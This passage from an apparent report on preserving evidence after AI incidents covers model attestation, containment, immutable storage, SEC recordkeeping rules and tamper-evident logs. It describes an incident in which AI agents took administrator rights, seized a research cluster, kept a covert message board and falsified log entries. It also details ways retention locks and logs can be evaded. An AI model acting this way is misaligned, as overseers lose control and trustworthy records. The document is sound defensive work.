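Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access to a model: white-box for its owner, grey-box for a business using it, and black-box for an outsider who sees only its behaviour. An investigator's level depends on the evidence they can obtain rather than their job title, and real cases such as METR's often fall between levels.

The evidence an investigator can preserve depends on their level of access. With white-box access, they can hash and sign the weights and datasets. With grey-box access, they can freeze dated copies of the document store, logs and configuration. With black-box access, they can keep the inputs and outputs, with their timestamps and whatever version name the provider reports.

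The evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to reach. Training data and weights can reveal whether someone poisoned a model, but the developer controls them. Both are stable, so they come last in the order of volatility, but an outsider should still ask for them early because the developer might replace or retire the model before anyone has agreed on access.

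### Model version attestation

In the worked example of the financial assistant, the regulator preserves transcripts and the version name it was given, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can test the new model, but it won't know whether this is the system that steered clients towards the fraudulent product.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, document store and serving conditions that produced it. A version name in a log does not provide this, because one name may cover several successive models and anyone who can edit the log can change the name. A workable attestation might contain hashes of the weights, instructions and settings, an identifier for the document snapshot, and a signature that the team running the model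 cannot forge. Dehghantanha and Homayoun do not specify a mechanism and note that the EU's AI Act does not define one either.

Vela and Pellicer's frozen classifier puts part of this idea into practice on a small scale. Their software can apply the certified model to case evidence but cannot retrain it, and the hash identifies its exact weights and configuration. This is much easier to do for one small classifier than for the many checkpoints a lab runs at once. OpenAI's first sweep in July missed a checkpoint from the model family the company was shutting down, which suggests that even listing the versions in use can be hard.

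### Why a rerun is a new experiment

Investigators can examine a preserved disk again and get the same bytes, but running a preserved model again produces new behaviour, which may differ from the original behaviour even if every file is intact.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. One different choice early in a run can lead the agent to open a different file and adopt a different plan. Using the same random seed helps reproduce a run, but the outcome also depends on the inference settings, the retrieved documents, the state of every tool and, in some services, which model the provider's software selects. A website may have changed since the first run. In July the agents also reacted to one another's messages, so a faithful rerun of one agent would have to recreate the others.

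Reruns can therefore mislead in both directions. If the model misbehaves again, this shows that it can do so under the new conditions, but not that the same cause was at work the first time. If it behaves well, that may mean very little. A model that takes a forbidden action in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never doing so in 100 independent reruns, and investigators would need about 300 reruns to bring that chance down to 5%. A suspect could also exploit the uncertainty by blaming chance for something that an engineer had arranged.

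Reruns are still useful when investigators treat them as experiments. In the financial example, the firm tests whether a suspicious entry in its document store could have caused the bad advice, and finds that the entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour, which weakens that explanation. A report on such tests should give the number of runs, the settings, and every known difference from the original conditions. Preserving the weights keeps these experiments possible.

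Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their process as a first scaffold that nobody has evaluated across a set of real investigations. Their order of volatility is a reasonable checklist, but it doesn't have the standing of the older guidance. Its black-box stage also depends on a form of attestation that the field hasn't developed yet.

### Stopping harm and preserving evidence

Responders want to cut off a misbehaving agent immediately, while investigators want the system left unchanged. Isolating the agent can serve both aims, because without network access it can do less damage and has fewer ways to alter records. Kent and colleagues advise choosing a form of containment that reduces the risk enough and keeps the evidence intact whenever possible.

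Stopping an agent can still conflict with preserving evidence, because ending its process destroys what was in memory. Brezinski and Killalea warn that even disconnecting a machine may trigger a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence when it loses its connection. Leaving the agent running is also dangerous, as the eight days after the alert of 27 June showed. In the EU, the law also bars a provider from altering certain systems in ways that could affect the investigation until it has informed the authorities.

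When nobody is in immediate danger, the following sequence for the first hours protects most of the evidence:

1. **Suspend automatic deletion.** Someone outside the implicated team places a legal hold on logs, transcripts, staff messages, sandbox disks and interim checkpoints. This takes minutes and changes nothing on the suspect machine. The hold should not be visible to the suspect. Kent and colleagues give a similar warning about switching on extra logging during an incident, which can alter evidence and alert an attacker.
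2. **Take a snapshot.** If the agent runs in a virtual machine, responders can pause it from the software layer underneath and copy its memory and disk together. They don't have to trust any program inside the machine, and the agent stops acting while they work.
3. **Isolate the system.** Responders block its network routes and revoke its credentials, including any that the agent may have copied or created.
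4. **Copy the evidence out.** The evidence custodian moves the snapshots to storage that the suspect and the usual administrators cannot control, and compares the hashes. A snapshot left in the original account is only as safe as that account.
5. **Repair.** Engineers rebuild the system only after the custodian has confirmed that the copies are complete and readable, and that someone knows what is in them.

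Brezinski and Killalea recommend isolating a machine before collecting evidence from it. This order makes sense for a physical machine because copying its disk may take hours, during which an intruder could remain connected. A snapshot of a virtual machine can take seconds or minutes, so taking it before isolation usually adds little delay and guards against a deadman switch that erases evidence when the machine is disconnected.

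Containment must come first when the harm is likely to grow faster than responders can take a snapshot, such as when an agent is attacking another company, spreading to new machines or copying out secrets. It must also come first if the suspect has the rights to delete the snapshots, since waiting would endanger the evidence as well. By 19 July, when OpenAI's agents controlled the research cluster, stopping them immediately was right. The case for a snapshot was stronger on 27 June, since pausing the evaluation while copying the message board would have meant losing some research time.

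Even when containment is urgent, responders can choose methods that destroy less evidence. Pausing an agent preserves more than killing it. Disabling an account stops its use but retains its permissions and history, which deletion may remove. OpenAI's responders chose the less destructive option for the message-board repositories but not for the agents' administrator accounts. Reinstalling the compromised machines was repair rather than containment. Once the agents had lost their access, briefly delaying the reinstallation to copy the machines would have carried much less risk than delaying containment.

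The harm a pause can do depends on what the system is used for. Kent and colleagues warn that taking a critical system offline for several hours can cause substantial losses. Pausing an internal evaluation mostly wastes computing time, but pausing a model that hospitals or banks rely on could itself cause harm. A lab should decide in advance which systems its on-call staff may freeze without asking anyone.

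### The overwritten recording of Alaska Airlines flight 1282

The first step in that sequence is easy to forget in an emergency. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely with its cockpit voice recorder undamaged. The recorder was designed to hold at least the last two hours of sound and to keep recording while the aircraft had power, so somebody had to pull its circuit breaker before new sound replaced the old.

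The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), puts the blowout at 17:12 and the start of the surviving audio at 18:31, more than an hour after landing. The recording of the emergency was lost because nobody saved it in time, although the crew and the airline had more than an hour and a half after landing to do so.

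Two days after the accident, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the event was chaotic and that the maintenance team reached the recorder at about the two-hour mark, according to Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024). The times in the final report suggest a longer delay. The recorder held two hours of sound starting at 18:31, so it must have run until about 20:30, more than three hours after the blowout.

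Investigators still found the cause from other evidence. The flight data recorder held about 68 hours of measurements, and marks on the recovered panel showed that four bolts had been missing. But they lost evidence about the people on board. The captain and a flight attendant had been unable to reach each other over the intercom, and the NTSB could not determine whether anything besides the noise was responsible. It therefore could not say whether the solution was to change equipment, procedures or training.

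Alaska Airlines' manual had told the crew to pull the breaker as soon as possible once the aircraft was secure. Preserving the recording therefore depended on tired people at the end of an emergency, whose conduct the recording would help investigators judge. The airline later had dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers share the responsibility. An AI lab that relies on the team running an evaluation to save the logs has the same weakness as the airline's original procedure.

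Overwritten cockpit audio has hampered more than 20 NTSB investigations since October 2018, including that of Flight 1282. The board recommended 25-hour recorders in October 2018, after a near-disaster at San Francisco airport in 2017 in which an airliner lined up with a taxiway occupied by other aircraft. European rules already required 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built from 2021. The US Congress mandated them in May 2024, four months after the Flight 1282 blowout. The Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule issued on 2 February, extends the requirement to more types of new aircraft.

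Airliners and other transport aircraft with at least 30 passenger seats must have the longer recorder if they were built after 16 May 2025. Heavy aircraft with fewer seats must have it if they are built on or after 2 February 2027, a date the FAA (2026) repeated in an August notice to operators. Manufacturers of lighter aircraft have until February 2029 to comply. The 2024 law separately gives operators until May 2030 to refit existing airliners.

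The FAA estimates that longer recording adds at most $5,209 to the cost of each recorder on new aircraft, or about $70 million across the industry over 20 years. Replacing the recorders on the roughly 23,000 existing aircraft that carry one would cost about $580 million for the equipment alone. Similarly, building longer retention into AI systems from the start would probably cost less than adding it to many services later.

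Pilots' unions objected that longer recordings could leak, lead to punishment, or make crews speak less openly. The FAA replied that it is barred from using the recordings for civil penalties or action against a pilot's certificate, but it conceded that it does not control what airlines do with recordings they own. Lab staff could reasonably raise the same objection to a long archive of their messages, and separate control of the archive would partly address it.

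A longer window also helps only if someone notices the problem before the window closes. Three of the cases on the NTSB's list involved delayed notification, and some aircraft flew several more legs before anyone reported an incident. In OpenAI's case, 46 days passed between the first known message on the agents' board and the security alert on 27 June. With a 30-day retention period, the earliest records would have expired 16 days before that alert.

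## Storage that cannot be overwritten

A longer retention period would have kept the earliest messages on the agents' board from expiring, but an administrator can usually shorten the period. Agents with administrator rights over Artifactory could probably have done the same. Immutable storage, also called WORM ("write once, read many") storage, prevents anyone, including administrators, from overwriting or deleting a record until a set time has passed.

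Several familiar safeguards resemble storage that cannot be overwritten but do not protect records from an administrator. Whoever runs a backup system can normally delete the backups. An append-only log has no command for changing old entries, but someone who controls the underlying disk can still edit the file. Encryption stops people without the key from reading a file, but not from deleting it. Read-only permissions prevent edits, but an administrator can change those permissions.

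### How a retention lock works in Amazon S3

Cloud providers sell immutability as a setting on an object store, a service that holds files ("objects") in containers ("buckets"). AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes the version in S3, the storage service of Amazon's cloud business. Suppose a lab uses it for the transcript of an agent's run, number 4471:

1. An engineer turns on versioning and Object Lock for the bucket, which AWS's *Configuring S3 Object Lock* requires before anyone can lock a file. With versioning, saving a file under an existing name creates a new version beside the old one.
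2. The engineer gives the bucket a default retention period of 365 days.
3. The logging service uploads the transcript on 1 March 2026. S3 adds 365 days to the time of creation and stores the result, 1 March 2027, as the date until which this version stays locked.
4. On 10 March someone uploads an altered transcript under the same name. S3 accepts it as a second version with its own date, and the original stays locked.
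5. The same person tries to delete the transcript. An ordinary delete command appears to work: S3 reports success and places a "delete marker" on top, so the file seems to be gone. A command to delete the original version permanently, using its version identifier, fails.
6. On 1 March 2027 the lock on the original expires, and anyone with the ordinary permission can delete it.

The fourth and fifth steps can mislead investigators. A program that requests run 4471 without specifying a version will get the altered file or a "file not found" error, even though the original is still stored. Investigators should therefore request the full list of versions and record the version identifier in the custody record. The list is also evidence of when somebody tried to replace or remove the file.

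A retention period has one of two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can shorten the period or delete the file. The S3 web console includes the override for this mode in its requests by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked file there without an extra step. In compliance mode, no user can shorten the period or delete the file, including the account's root user, which is the most powerful login. A legal hold is independent of both modes and has no end date.

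| Type of lock | When it ends | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Retention period, governance mode | On the set date | Anyone with the bypass permission |
| Retention period, compliance mode | On the set date | No user, although deleting the whole account deletes the file |
| Legal hold | When someone removes it | Anyone with the legal-hold permission |

Governance mode is useful for testing a retention period before making it permanent, but it is a poor choice for evidence if an administrator may be implicated. A legal hold suits an investigation because nobody knows at the start how long the case will last, but it has a similar weakness. Whoever removes the hold can immediately delete the file unless a retention period is also running.

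AWS offers a stronger option, called an event hold, for cases of unknown length. The lab sets a duration, say one year, and the file stays locked while the hold is on and for a year after someone releases it. In compliance mode, a suspect who released the hold early would still have to wait a year before deleting the file, which gives the evidence custodian time to notice.

Google Cloud applies the lock to a bucket's retention policy, which also covers files already in the bucket. Once an administrator locks the policy, nobody can remove it or shorten the retention period, though an administrator can lengthen it. Until then, an administrator can remove the policy, so a lab that forgets to lock it has much less protection than it may think. The policy also does not protect a file's editable metadata, the labels attached to it. Details such as the model version and time of capture therefore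 belong inside the file, since someone could alter the labels without touching the file itself.

AWS and Microsoft, whose Azure cloud has a comparable lock, both cite assessments of their products against US financial rules by Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy. Cohasset did not examine how any particular customer had set up the products, and AWS adds the condition "when properly configured". A lab can check its own configuration with S3 Inventory, which AWS says can show the lock status of many files at once. Someone outside the storage team should read the result.

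### Where the lock stops helping

A lab can get evidence deleted even in compliance mode by closing the AWS account that holds it. Outsiders whom the lab had allowed to read the evidence from their own accounts lose access immediately, and AWS deletes the contents after 90 days unless the account is reopened. To reopen it, the lab has to contact AWS and pay any outstanding bill within 30 days of the closure. Only the root user can close a standalone account, but a company that manages its accounts as a group can close most of them from a central console.

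Google Cloud automatically blocks the deletion of a project that contains a locked bucket, but a project owner can remove the block. Data can also be lost if a customer stops paying Microsoft, which then applies its ordinary contract terms on data retention, even where a retention policy is active. The lock only delays loss in these cases, and the lasting remedy is a second locked copy in an account that the evidence custodian owns and pays for.

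**Destroying the encryption key** leaves a locked file in place but makes it unreadable. AWS warns that deleting a key in its key service is irreversible and generally makes the data encrypted under it unrecoverable. Whoever schedules the deletion must set a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which the lab can cancel the deletion if somebody notices it. Google Cloud doesn't let anyone destroy a key version while a file encrypted with it is within a locked retention period or under a hold, but an administrator can still disable the key, which makes the files unreadable until somebody enables it again. A custodian who holds the files but not the keys can't guarantee access to the evidence, so the custodian needs control of both and an alert when anyone schedules a key for deletion.

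Tenable's *Ensure That Retention Policies on Cloud Storage Buckets Used for Exporting Logs*, a configuration check from a security company, rightly recommends locking the buckets that receive a system's logs so that an intruder or malicious insider cannot cover their tracks. Locking protects the records already in the bucket, but an insider can still stop the export, and the bucket will then hold no record of what happens afterwards. The lab therefore also needs an alarm that goes off when logs stop arriving. The logging service could write a numbered record every minute, and a monitor outside the engineers' control could page someone when a number is missing. A daily comparison with an independent count, such as the provider's usage bill, would catch an export that drops only some of the records. These checks could also have revealed early that some of the July transcripts stopped too soon.

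A retention period that is too short is easy to miss. According to AWS, the minimum in S3 is one day and there is no maximum, so a report that the lock is "on" is of little use without the period. Settings attached to an individual upload also override the bucket's default. A logging service, or an agent that has taken over its credentials, could therefore store records for a day in a bucket that everyone believes keeps them for a year. The bucket's owner can prevent this with a rule that sets a minimum period for each upload. The same rule can set a maximum, which matters because an agent with permission to write could otherwise fill the store with junk that the lab has to pay for and cannot delete.

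The July incident gives a sense of how long the lock should last. A 90-day lock on the first known board message would have expired on 10 August, five days before METR's last visit, unless someone had extended it after the June alert. Extending a lock is easy in S3, where anyone with permission to set the period can lengthen it, but a person or an automatic rule has to do it.

A lock does not help if the data was false when it was written. Like hashing, a lock would have protected the entries that agents falsified in July along with the true ones. It might even have made the false ones more convincing, because people tend to trust a record that nobody could have changed. It helps to capture the record outside the agent's reach, for example at the gateway that carries traffic between the model and its tools, and to keep a second record under different control.

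Transcripts are safer when they are locked soon after they are written. If the logging service uploads a transcript only when the run ends, an agent with access to the file can edit it throughout the run. If the service uploads new text every few seconds, the agent has only those seconds to edit it before it is locked, and a later edit shows up as a mismatch with the locked copy.

With those additions, locked storage would have answered two of the questions that the July records left open. A continuous locked copy of the message board, starting in May, would have survived the rebuild on 6 July. It would also have shown whether agents deleted messages between 13 and 20 July, since the copy would still contain them. Both benefits depend on preventing the agents from controlling the export. An export running on the cluster that they took over could have stopped or sent false data, although the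 material it had already delivered would have been safe.

### SEC Rule 17a-4(f)

US securities brokers have worked under such a rule since 1997. Rule 17a-4(f) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers that kept regulatory records electronically to store them only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC says in the Federal Register (2022) that it had optical disks in mind. In 2003 it accepted systems that combine hardware and software controls, and in 2019 it confirmed that software alone could be enough, an interpretation that covers cloud retention locks.

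In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a broker may instead use a system that can recreate an original record after someone modifies or deletes it. The system has to keep a complete, timestamped audit trail containing:

- every modification and deletion;
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record;
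- the identity of the individual who did it, where there is one;
- whatever else is needed to establish that the record is authentic and to rebuild the original.

The change took effect in January 2023, and brokers had to comply by May. They may still use WORM storage for all their records, or use it for some and an audit trail for others.

Brokers had complained that WORM systems were expensive and useful only for compliance. Their business systems changed with every transaction, while the WORM copy was a snapshot that was hard to search. According to the Federal Register, the regulator's examiners normally received records from the business systems and asked for the WORM copy only when they suspected alteration.

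That exception matters most for an AI lab. The SEC designed the audit trail to give the same protection as WORM storage, and for routine supervision it may well do so. But an audit trail is a record on a running system, and its value depends on who administers that system. A broker that switches entirely to audit trails no longer has a WORM copy to give examiners who suspect tampering. A lab that did the same would have no such copy when investigating its own storage engineers. An audit trail makes sense for ordinary business records, and a lock makes sense for the transcripts, identity logs and code history that an investigation would need.

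Some trade associations wanted a looser rule that would only require firms to maintain "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted examiners to be able to test whether a firm can produce the original record. Labs can run a similar test, in which somebody outside the storage team picks a file at random, asks an administrator to try to delete it, and then checks that the original is still readable.

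The rule also requires the system to verify automatically that it has captured each record completely and accurately. This catches damaged or partial uploads.

One commenter pointed out to the SEC that automated processes, rather than people, often change records. The SEC therefore made the audit trail cover automated actions, but it requires the trail to identify who made a change only when that was a person. That isn't enough for a lab where AI agents do much of the work, so the lab's audit trail should also record which agent made the change, under whose credentials and on whose instructions.

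The second part of the rule deals with access. The original version required a broker that kept its records only electronically to engage a third party who could download them and who promised in writing to give them to regulators if the broker failed to. Critics said this was outdated and exposed client data to leaks and cyberattacks. The SEC proposed to replace the third party with a senior officer at the broker, and several commenters objected. NCC Group argued that an independent route to the records gives a broker a reason to cooperate from the outset. Another firm, which serves brokers as a third party, said its regular meetings with clients' compliance and IT staff helped clients manage their records properly. This is plausible, though the firm stood to lose business under the proposal.

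The final rule allows either arrangement. An executive officer who takes on the duty may appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists but remains responsible for it. A cloud provider that stores a broker's records can give a separate undertaking not to obstruct the regulator's access if the broker can reach the records without the provider's help.

The officer option is flawed for an AI lab because, if a senior executive is under suspicion, the person who promised to produce the evidence may be that executive or one of their colleagues. NCC Group's argument is stronger for labs than for brokers, whom regulators examine routinely. An outside party with its own working access could produce the records even if the lab's leadership refused.

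### What locked storage would cost

This example uses round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any real lab. Suppose a lab's models read and write one trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) a day. At four bytes each, the tokens take up 4 TB a day, or about 1.46 PB a year. The example also assumes a price of $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud providers have charged for ordinary storage in recent years. Actual prices vary by provider, region and how quickly the customer needs the data back.

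| What the lab keeps | Assumption | Data held | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text for a year | 4 TB a day | 1,460 TB | $29,200 |
| Full sandbox disks for a year | 10,000 disks a day, 20 GB each | 73,000 TB | $1,460,000 |
| Full sandbox disks for a week | The same | 1,400 TB | $28,000 |
| Hourly checkpoints for a year | 2 TB each | 17,520 TB | $350,400 |
| Daily checkpoints for a year | 2 TB each | 730 TB | $14,600 |

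Once the archive is full, storing a rolling year of text costs about $350,000 a year, a small sum for a company that runs models on this scale. Compression would lower the cost. The cost would be higher if the trillion tokens counted only new text, because an agent's software typically resends much of the conversation to the model at every step, and a log that saved each request in full would store the same passages hundreds of times.

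A week of full disk copies takes up nearly as much space as a year of text, so it makes sense to keep the copies briefly and extend the lock only for runs that look suspicious. Storing only the files that each agent changed would save much more. If those files came to 1 GB per run, a day's disks would need 10 TB instead of 200 TB.

The checkpoints in the table are for a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each. Saving the extra data needed to resume training would make each one several times larger. The cost again depends mainly on how often checkpoints are locked, so a lab might lock one a day and let the others expire.

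Microsoft charges nothing extra for the capacity used to store locked data, but warns that keeping many versions can increase the bill. It also advises against locking the disk of a running virtual machine, because the lock either blocks every write or saves each write as a new version. Responders should take a snapshot of the disk first, then lock the finished copy.

Mistakes cost more than the lock itself. If someone uploads a petabyte of irrelevant data in compliance mode with a ten-year retention period, the lab will pay $20,000 a month, or $2.4 million in total, and can delete the data early only by closing the account.

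### Personal data and dangerous material

The main objection to locking everything, more than cost, is that a lab then cannot delete sensitive or dangerous material for years, even when a user asks, privacy law requires it, or someone realises how harmful a leak would be. Transcripts contain whatever users typed, including medical details, private letters and trade secrets. They may also contain material that is dangerous in the wrong hands, such as working attack code, stolen passwords or another company's files. The preserved July records, for example, may include some of Hugging Face's private code and data.

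A lock prevents deletion but doesn't affect who can read the file, so the lab can still keep the archive encrypted, limit who may open it and record every access. For stolen passwords, a better remedy is to cancel them, which makes the preserved copy useless. Attack code stays dangerous until people fix the flaw it exploits, and for some material no fix exists.

Another proposal is to encrypt each user's data under a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. The locked file remains, but nobody can read it. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* calls such data "crypto-shredded". Google prevents the keys of locked files on its service from being destroyed until the files' retention periods end, so a lab that wanted to destroy keys earlier would have to encrypt the data before uploading it and manage the keys itself.

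A suspect could also destroy evidence by destroying its encryption keys. A lab that can shred one user's transcripts for privacy reasons could do the same to the transcripts of an embarrassing run. Dual control, which requires at least two authorised parties to approve an action, reduces this danger if one of them is the evidence custodian. A locked record of each key destruction, with the reason and the names of the approvers, would also help.

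The objection is persuasive against locking every transcript for several years, but much weaker against locking everything briefly and then keeping the records of an open case locked for longer. A lab could put a set the size of METR's, about 1,300 transcripts, under a long lock, tightly restrict who can read it, and let the rest expire after a few months.

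## Logs that reveal tampering

Even when a retention lock protects a record, an investigator who receives a file from the lab cannot tell from the file alone whether it matches the locked copy. With a tamper-evident log, an administrator can still edit or delete entries, but anyone who holds a short value computed from the log at an earlier date can detect the change.

### Hash chains

In an ordinary log each entry stands alone, so an administrator can change one line and leave the rest as they were. A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording the runs of AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents. The hash of entry number i is

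Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, Xᵢ is the content of the entry, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. C₀ is a fixed starting value. The table shows an invented log of four entries, with shortened hashes.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent starts test 12 | 5b0e | 5b0e |
| 2 | 09:04 Agent edits the results file | c417 | 71ba |
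| 3 | 09:05 Monitor raises an alert | 9a6d | 08f2 |
| 4 | 09:10 Engineer dismisses the alert | 2f83 | e94c |

If the engineer changes "edits" to "reads" in entry 2, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 71ba where the log has c417, so the check fails at that entry. If the engineer also replaces the stored hash of entry 2, the check fails at entry 3, whose hash depends on the old value c417.

But an engineer who controls the log can recalculate every hash to the end, as the last column shows. The rewritten chain passes every check, because the calculation uses no secret and a laptop can redo a million entries in seconds. Shortening the log is even easier. If the engineer deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining two still form a valid chain.

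A chain is still useful because its last hash depends on the entire history. If someone outside the engineer's control recorded the hash 2f83 at 09:10, a log whose fourth hash is e94c cannot be the same log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do from a separate machine, states that only a hash stored elsewhere can expose a privileged user who rewrites the whole table. Its software provides the latest hash on request so that operators can put it in a locked storage bucket or a public log.

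### Keys that change after every entry

In the 1990s Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey considered a machine that an attacker might take over and that had only occasional contact with a trusted one. Their method, which Schneier and Kelsey describe in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, adds a secret that the logging machine keeps replacing:

1. Before the log starts, the logging machine and the trusted machine share a secret key, A₀.
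2. For each entry, the logging machine calculates the chain hash and then seals it with the current key, Aᵢ. The seal is a message authentication code, a fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce.
3. The machine calculates the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and permanently erases Aᵢ.

Hash functions work in one direction only, so a later key doesn't reveal an earlier one. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 and can write whatever comes next, but cannot produce a new seal for entry 300. The intruder can delete entries 400 to 500, but cannot replace them or close the log early with a valid final entry. The trusted machine still has A₀, from which it can calculate every key, so it will detect the damage at the next contact. A small gap remains, because an intruder who arrives after the logging machine has written an entry but before it has erased the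 key can still change that entry.

This is called forward security. It is useful when an agent breaks into a server that has already been keeping logs for some time. In OpenAI's case, agents are first known to have gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June, so such a log could have protected entries from May and most of June, but none from after the takeover.

It offers much less protection against an engineer who has run the server since it was installed, because that engineer could have copied A₀ on the first day. In a mailing-list message that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey made the same point, that these logs work only if the machine is uncompromised when it writes them. Whoever holds A₀ on the trusted machine can also forge the entire log, so the evidence custodian should hold A₀.

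Schneier and Kelsey add that their method is unnecessary when the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, because it can send each entry there immediately. Most servers in a lab's data centre have such a connection, so changing keys are most useful for machines that a lab deliberately isolates, such as a test environment with no network access.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

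Checking one entry in a hash chain against the last hash takes every hash in between. That is a problem for an outside auditor who wants to check a few entries in a very long log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved it with a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

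```
                     root
              /               \
          h1234               h5678
         /     \             /     \
      h12       h34       h56       h78
     /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h6 is the hash of entry 6, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 joined together, and so on up the tree, so changing any entry changes the root.

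An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry belongs to the log with a given root. To prove that entry 6 is in the log, the administrator hands over the entry and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor then does the following:

1. hashes the entry to get h6;
2. combines h5 and h6 to get h56;
3. combines h56 and h78 to get h5678;
4. combines h1234 and h5678, and compares the result with the root obtained earlier.

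If they match, the entry is one of the eight used to calculate the root. The auditor has learned nothing about the other seven except some hashes.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash takes 32 bytes. In a hash chain of the same length, an auditor checking a random entry would need an average of about 524,000 hashes, or about 17 MB. Crosby and Wallach loaded their prototype with 80 million entries from their department's servers. A proof took about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain, and one processor core could add 1,750 signed entries a second.

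A **consistency proof** shows that a log has gained new entries without any change to the old ones. Suppose the auditor holds the root from when the log had six entries, which was H(h1234 ‖ h56). The log now has eight. The administrator supplies h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor uses the first two to rebuild the old root and all three to rebuild the new one. If somebody had changed entry 3, the new root would be computed from a different h1234, and no single value of h1234 would reproduce both roots.

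The largest use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) specify in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and a certificate issued to the wrong party lets an impostor pose as a bank, for example. Certificate authorities so submit the certificates they issue to public logs, where the owner of a web address can look for ones they didn't request. The specification limits a consistency proof to 21 hashes for a log of about a million entries. It also requires a different prefix byte for hashing an entry than for hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

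Certificate Transparency also uses receipts. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. If the certificate is missing later, the receipt is evidence against the log's operator. In a lab, the gateway that carries an agent's tool calls could collect similar receipts, and the custodian could keep them. If an administrator dropped an entry, its receipt would show that the log had accepted it.

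These proofs reveal tampering only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach treat the machine that runs the log as completely untrusted, but assume that at least one auditor is honest and that every root has some chance of being checked. If an administrator knows that nobody will check a particular root, they can change the entries that depend on it without being detected.

Crosby and Wallach's version of the tree also allows some deletion. The log's operator and its auditors agree in advance which kinds of entry must stay, and the operator can later prove that it deleted only other kinds. In one test, Crosby and Wallach kept only the entries from a single server, about 2% of the log, and could still check the rest of the tree. This could help a lab that has to remove users' text but keep its security records. *aiAuthZ* uses a simpler method, which erases the encrypted contents of old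 rows but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be checked.

### Outside witnesses

A Merkle tree doesn't stop an administrator from rewriting the whole log and calculating a new root. As with a hash chain, someone outside the lab has to hold an earlier value to detect this. Crosby and Wallach mention publishing roots in a newspaper, where nobody can recall every copy. A root is only 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal what the entries contain, so a lab could send one to a regulator, an outside investigator or even a competitor.

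A root protects only the log entries it covers. If a lab sends outsiders a root every hour, an administrator can rewrite up to an hour of entries before any outsider has a root that would expose the change.

A subtler way to cheat is to show different readers different versions of a log, which engineers call a split view. Suppose a lab's log has 5,000 entries, and an administrator prepares two versions that differ in entry 3,210. An auditor receives the root of the true version and a regulator receives the root of the altered one. Each version has a valid tree, so both readers get valid proofs as long as the administrator always gives each reader proofs from the same version. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing methods can miss a split view, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

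The auditor and the regulator can expose the split by comparing roots. Two different roots for the same 5,000 entries, both signed with the lab's key, prove that someone with that key presented two histories. Relying on readers to compare roots is risky, so newer systems have outsiders do it routinely. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* says these outsiders, called witnesses, coordinate to keep everyone's view the same and verify that logs only grow. Each witness stores the last root it accepted. When a new root arrives, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, a reader can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

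The minimum number of witness signatures determines how many dishonest witnesses an administrator needs to get two conflicting versions of a log signed. With five witnesses and a minimum of two, the administrator could have two witnesses sign one version and a different two sign the other. With a minimum of three, any two groups share at least one witness, who would refuse to sign the second version if honest. With a minimum of four, any two groups share at least three witnesses, so at least three would have to be dishonest for both versions to be signed. This overlap is guaranteed only if all readers use the same list of witnesses.

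According to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, newer logs differ from Certificate Transparency in two ways: the party that writes the entries also runs the log, and readers check inclusion proofs rather than promises of inclusion. An AI lab that logs its own agents would also both write the entries and run the log, which makes the witnesses more important.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these techniques for AI agents. The software chains every action, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and publishes the tree's root on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. Publishing one root for every 100 actions cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. In tests on synthetic records, the software detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history,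 with no false alarms.

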